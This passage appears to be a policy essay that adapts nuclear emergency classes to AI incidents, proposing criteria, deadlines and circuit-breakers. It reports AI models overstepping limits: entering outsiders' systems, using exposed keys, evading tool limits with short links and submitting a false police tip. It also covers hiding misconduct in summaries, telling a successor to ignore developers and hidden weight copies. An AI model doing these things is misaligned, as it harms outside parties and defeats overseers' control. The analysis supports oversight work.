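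Ortega concedes that the rule also rewards developers for claiming little, and suggests that the agency review each case and insist on some broad claims. But almost any misbehaviour slightly weakens a broad claim, and Ortega does not say how much weakening should count.

It would help if the claims included numbers. Suppose a developer claims that its model takes an unauthorised action in no more than one in 100,000 tasks. If that is true, the developer should expect at most 100 such actions over ten million tasks. A count of 105 would be little evidence against the claim, but a count of 150 would be very unlikely if the claim were true. The developer could therefore set a threshold between those two counts before release.

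Ortega's proposal covers only models already in public use. Developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too, and they would need to, because recent incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, have often begun in a company's own training or tests.

### Barriers without a theory of accidents

Engineers know how a meltdown unfolds, so they can choose barriers for a reactor. The most serious difference between the two fields is that nobody has a comparable account of how an AI model would escape control. Somani and colleagues found no consensus even on which abilities would make it possible.

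A nuclear crew can count a barrier as lost without knowing why it failed. An AI developer could similarly list its safeguards and track which ones are working. The list might include the isolation of the test environment, the filters that block dangerous requests, the monitor that checks the model's actions, and the staff's ability to shut the model down.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases that such a list could have caught early. Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's testing partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. They were also running without the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's released models, as is normal in these tests. Two barriers were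 missing before the models did anything wrong, and a rule based on the number of missing barriers could have stopped the tests then, provided somebody checked the connection.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) supports this approach. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception and related dangers, considers the science of capabilities too immature to govern by. It would have developers limit three things that they can look up or decide for themselves:

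- the deployment context, such as whether the model works in a power station or a shop
- its affordances, meaning the tools it can use, such as a web browser
- its permissions, meaning what it may do without a person's approval

Apollo intends these as ways to prevent accidents, but they would also make good criteria. For example, "The model has a working internet connection that its task does not allow" can be checked as directly as a water level, without guessing at the model's motives.

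The playbook's names for degrees of lost control are less useful as emergency classes because, like the INES ratings for nuclear accidents, they describe how bad an event turned out to be. Apollo drew 12 scenarios from 130 published works and sorted them by how severe the harm was and how hard it would be to stop. "Deviation" causes less economic damage than American agencies require for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control is very costly but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is human extinction, so nobody could declare it.

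Some AI safeguards also fail only part of the time. While training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that 2.15% of the model's monitored working summaries included instructions to itself to hide mistakes or misconduct, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026). The figure for GPT-6 Astra was 0.27%. A developer could set a percentage limit, as NEI does for failed cladding. But nobody can yet calculate how much danger follows from 2% of summaries containing such instructions, the way engineers can calculate how much radioactivity a given amount of damaged cladding releases. For now, such a threshold could only show that a model was worse than earlier ones, much like the NRC's original white threshold for reactors.

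Models may also behave differently when they are being measured, and Business Standard reports Anthropic's concern that they could exploit gaps in monitoring. This matters more for ending an emergency than for declaring one, because a reading that suggests safety is weaker evidence than one that suggests danger. The nuclear scheme already leans towards caution in a similar way, since a shift manager can use judgement to raise the emergency class but not to override a criterion.

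### One alarm or thousands

A nuclear plant enters an emergency class as soon as it meets one criterion. This is workable because a reactor does so only once or twice a year, by the NRC's 1979 estimate. AI developers have far more incidents to handle. According to Anews' *Global AI companies investigating tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands by late September. Most had no known harm, and some came from tests designed to make the models misbehave.

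Whether a company can manage that many incidents depends on what each one requires. If it had 30,000 in a year and somebody spent 15 minutes classifying each one, the work would take 7,500 hours, or about four full-time staff, which a large developer could easily afford. If each incident also required a call to the government, officials would get about 82 calls a day from one company and would probably stop listening. Meeting one criterion can therefore be enough to put an incident in a low class that stays inside the company, but calls to outsiders need a stricter criterion.

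The any-one-is-enough rule should apply to alarms only after they have been reviewed, much as a reactor's sensors shut it down only when enough of them give the same signal. After finding its fourth incident late, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access. An initial scan of these records flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude then reviewed the flagged records and found the same four incidents, with no others as severe. With one serious incident for every 2.3 million flags, no one could act on each flag. But a review can catch only incidents in the records it covers. Anthropic's earlier scan, of about 141,000 records, missed a group that also turned out to have had internet access.

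### Two clocks

An American nuclear crew has 15 minutes to classify an emergency once the information is available, and instruments supply most of that information immediately. AI developers, by contrast, can take weeks to notice what their models have done.

| What a model did in 2026 | Date | Discovery | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered an outside organisation's system | January | August | About seven months |
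| An OpenAI model used access keys that it had found exposed online | 15 May | 25 May | 10 days |
| An unreleased OpenAI model told its next instance to ignore developers' messages | 18 July | 9 August | 22 days |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

A deadline that runs from discovery, like Ortega's 24-hour limit, won't shorten any of these delays. It may favour a developer that seldom checks its logs. Regulators could instead start the clock when a log records the action, so that leaving the log unread is itself a breach. That would be harsh if applied to every record a company keeps, but it seems fair for actions a model takes on other people's systems.

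Ortega chose 24 hours partly to give developers time to consult experts about whether an event counts. Nuclear crews avoid most of that wait because they report the emergency class first and explain the cause later. An AI developer could do the same by first sending a notice that gives only the class, the model and the system affected.

Nobody knows how much warning there would be before an AI emergency, so any deadline would be partly a guess. The NRC's limit for notifying local authorities was also partly a guess. It may have been stricter than necessary, but it was still useful because it erred on the side of speed. An AI deadline could also start short and change as evidence accumulates.

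Some failures will happen too fast for people to meet any response deadline. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, therefore separates two kinds of response. Circuit-breakers act automatically and are easy to reset, like trading halts in a stock market crash or the scram that shuts down a reactor. The paper recommends them for accidents, such as many agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow. For a system that is deliberately resisting control, it recommends that people escalate step by step, with increasingly senior approval, and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

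Developers have already started to use circuit-breakers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Similarly, a reactor scrams automatically first, and people then take longer to decide which emergency class to declare.

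Gruetzemacher's pairing of causes and responses is less convincing. In the first minute, staff may not know whether a model is resisting control or merely malfunctioning, and Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of scope. The accidental category also includes societies becoming too dependent on AI over many years, which would not trigger any automatic switch. It would be simpler to decide whether a machine or a person triggers a response by how disruptive and reversible that response is. A machine can end one task whatever the cause, because doing so is reversible and causes little disruption, but a person should decide whether to shut down a whole region's computers, which is disruptive and irreversible.

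### Who declares

There is no technical barrier to an AI company giving someone on duty the power to declare an emergency during tests and training runs, as a shift manager can at a nuclear plant. OpenAI already tracks signs of misbehaviour during training and uses them to decide whether to continue or modify a run. That practice would become an escalation trigger if the company set a written threshold and named a person to act when it is crossed.

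If a training run costs $2 million a day, a six-hour pause costs about $500,000, since the developer can resume from a saved copy. If the pause could avert a $1 billion loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss is above 0.05%. A manager whose bonus depends on the launch date might still hesitate to pause, which is a good reason to set the rule beforehand and protect whoever follows it.

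Like AI developers, shift managers at nuclear plants have a conflict of interest, because they work for the company that loses money when a reactor stops. Observable criteria and resident inspectors limit the effect of this conflict at nuclear plants. Wasil and colleagues proposed similar inspectors for AI companies, and a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency. Trained staff matter because declaring an emergency quickly achieves little if nobody competent answers the call.

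### Nowhere to evacuate

Local officials know which roads to close in a nuclear emergency because the reactor is in a fixed place. An AI model has no equivalent of the 10-mile emergency planning zone around a reactor, since a copy of the model could run on rented computers on another continent.

Until the model leaves the computers its developer controls, however, those computers serve as its site. The developer can take all the prepared actions for low classes there, such as ending tasks, cutting internet access and shutting down a cluster. The theft of a powerful model's weights should immediately trigger a high class, because it is probably the last event the developer can confirm from its own records, much as fuel damage is the last step a nuclear crew can reliably foresee.

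Gruetzemacher has planned for what comes later, with three classes of response.

| Class | Against a system that resists control | Against an accidental failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring; isolating the system | Automatic kill switches; checkpoints where a person must approve |
| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks; denying it computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators; emergency limits on computing |
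| 2 | Shutting off power and production | Shutdowns across several countries at once |

A Class 0 response is confined to a single data centre. A Class 2 response could disrupt food, water and medical supplies for billions of people, so Gruetzemacher would reserve it for threats worse than the catastrophe it would almost certainly cause, and generally would not make it automatic. A mistaken Class 2 response would do far more harm than the hurried evacuation at Fukushima. Gruetzemacher wants governments to make food, medicine and power supplies more resilient beforehand, partly so that officials would be willing to use strong measures when needed.

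Gruetzemacher's scheme lacks criteria for choosing a class. It defines Class 1 as an incident serious enough to merit significant restrictions on infrastructure, so an official must decide how serious an incident is before using the scheme to choose a response. Ortega's proposal has a criterion for reporting but no graded responses, so the two would be more useful together.

Hidden copies of a model are harder to deal with than fallout because they can last indefinitely, whereas radioactive material decays. Gruetzemacher imagines a system that stores its weights across many people's devices, along with a program that restarts it when the news suggests that officials have become less vigilant. Officials would have to find the copies before lifting restrictions, and might never be sure that they had found them all. They could at least warn likely targets, such as banks and hospitals, to disconnect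 or repair vulnerable systems, which is probably the nearest equivalent to telling people to stay indoors after a nuclear accident.

Most of the nuclear scheme doesn't apply to models whose weights anyone can download. Somani and colleagues point out that people can use and alter such models with little oversight, so there may be no logs to read and nobody on duty to declare an emergency. Developers would have to make the important decisions before release.

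### A trial on a false police tip

The table below is an illustration, not an existing standard. It covers a developer's own tests and internal use of its models. Meeting any one criterion for a class is enough to declare it, and someone on duty must do so within 15 minutes of the log entry or alarm that shows the criterion has been met.

| Illustrative class | Criteria | Prepared actions |
|---|---|---|
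| Notice | A model does something on an outsider's live system that its task does not expressly permit; or monitoring of models with internet access fails for an hour | End the task and pause similar ones; tell the affected party |
| Alert | A model gets past an access control on an outsider's system; or two safeguards are missing from the same task | Cut internet access for all tests of that kind; tell the government; search old logs |
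| Developer Emergency | Staff cannot stop a running model within 15 minutes; or someone copies the weights of a model above a capability threshold | Shut down the data centre involved; warn likely targets |
| General Emergency | A model above a capability threshold is running where its developer cannot stop it | Government and cloud companies cut off its computing power and network access |

For comparison, consider a trigger based on harm, like most of California's, which requires a death or an injury.

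At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about homicides. It did so during an automated Anthropic process in which the model invented and performed example tasks on randomly selected webpages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote, "I may have information regarding this case", and claimed to recall someone matching the description near a street named on the page, but the page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The website marked the tip as spam, so no investigator saw it.

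A harm-based trigger would not apply because the tip injured nobody, and this would be true even if detectives had spent a week looking for a witness who did not exist. It is also unclear whether a deception trigger would apply. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing Claude producing example content rather than trying to fool anyone, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

The Notice criterion does apply, but only because it counts anything the task does not expressly permit as unauthorised. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic had barred the model from buying things, opening or logging in to accounts, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but it had not ruled out filling in forms. If "unauthorised" meant "against instructions", Anthropic could have argued that the model had done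 nothing unauthorised. The Notice criterion instead requires the developer to think of what the model should do, which is easier than thinking of everything it shouldn't.

On paper, the person on duty should have declared a Notice by 11:42 p.m. and told the police soon afterwards.

| Date | What happened | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it and stops the testing process | 72 |
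| 7 October | Anthropic notifies the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic and the police make it public | 83 |

The police gave these dates, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) dates the notification to 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that company representatives met the police that day.

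By the police's dates, 72 of the 81 days passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. A 24-hour deadline from discovery would have brought the notice forward by only eight days. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", and either kind of trigger would have failed because of it. The Notice criterion was met in July, but nobody was checking for it. If the tip had sent detectives after an innocent person, a harm-based trigger might have applied, but the police could not have known that a model wrote the tip, and Anthropic would not have known either.

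Anthropic's circuit-breaker might not have helped, because it detects escape attempts and *unexpected* internet access, and this task was designed to use real websites. A simpler circuit-breaker would have held every form on a live website until someone approved it. After the discovery, Anthropic added a validation step and later suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That response goes further than the table's action for a Notice, but Anthropic had found other cases by then.

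Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes those cases, which provide a check on the table. Claude Mythos Preview exploited a flaw in a university's server to run commands there, which would be an Alert. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted real forms after being told to stop before the last step, which would be a Notice. Claude Mythos 5 used a token that a state agency's website gives to every visitor to reach data that normally cost money. That could be either class, depending on whether a token that anyone can have counts as an access control. Several models also used public link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Under a literal reading, each short link would be a Notice. Most of those would be false alarms, so the developer should declare one Notice for the group.

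The table's success with the police tip is weak evidence that it would catch the next case, because it is easy to write criteria that fit a case newspapers have already reported. The ambiguous cases are more informative because they show where the wording needs work before anyone relies on it.

On the day Anthropic published its report, Trump administration officials said that AI companies must now notify affected parties of security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. That rule may not cover a false tip. The police found no unauthorised access to their systems, so a company could argue that the tip wasn't a security incident, as OpenAI did about the wiki.

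Drills would show whether a developer could meet any of these deadlines. Somani and colleagues recommend regular exercises, and nuclear plants already hold them. To avoid contacting a real police department, a developer could set up a fake police website, have a model submit a false tip to it, and time how long the staff take to declare a Notice. If they take 72 days, the developer will know that they did not meet its 15-minute limit in practice.
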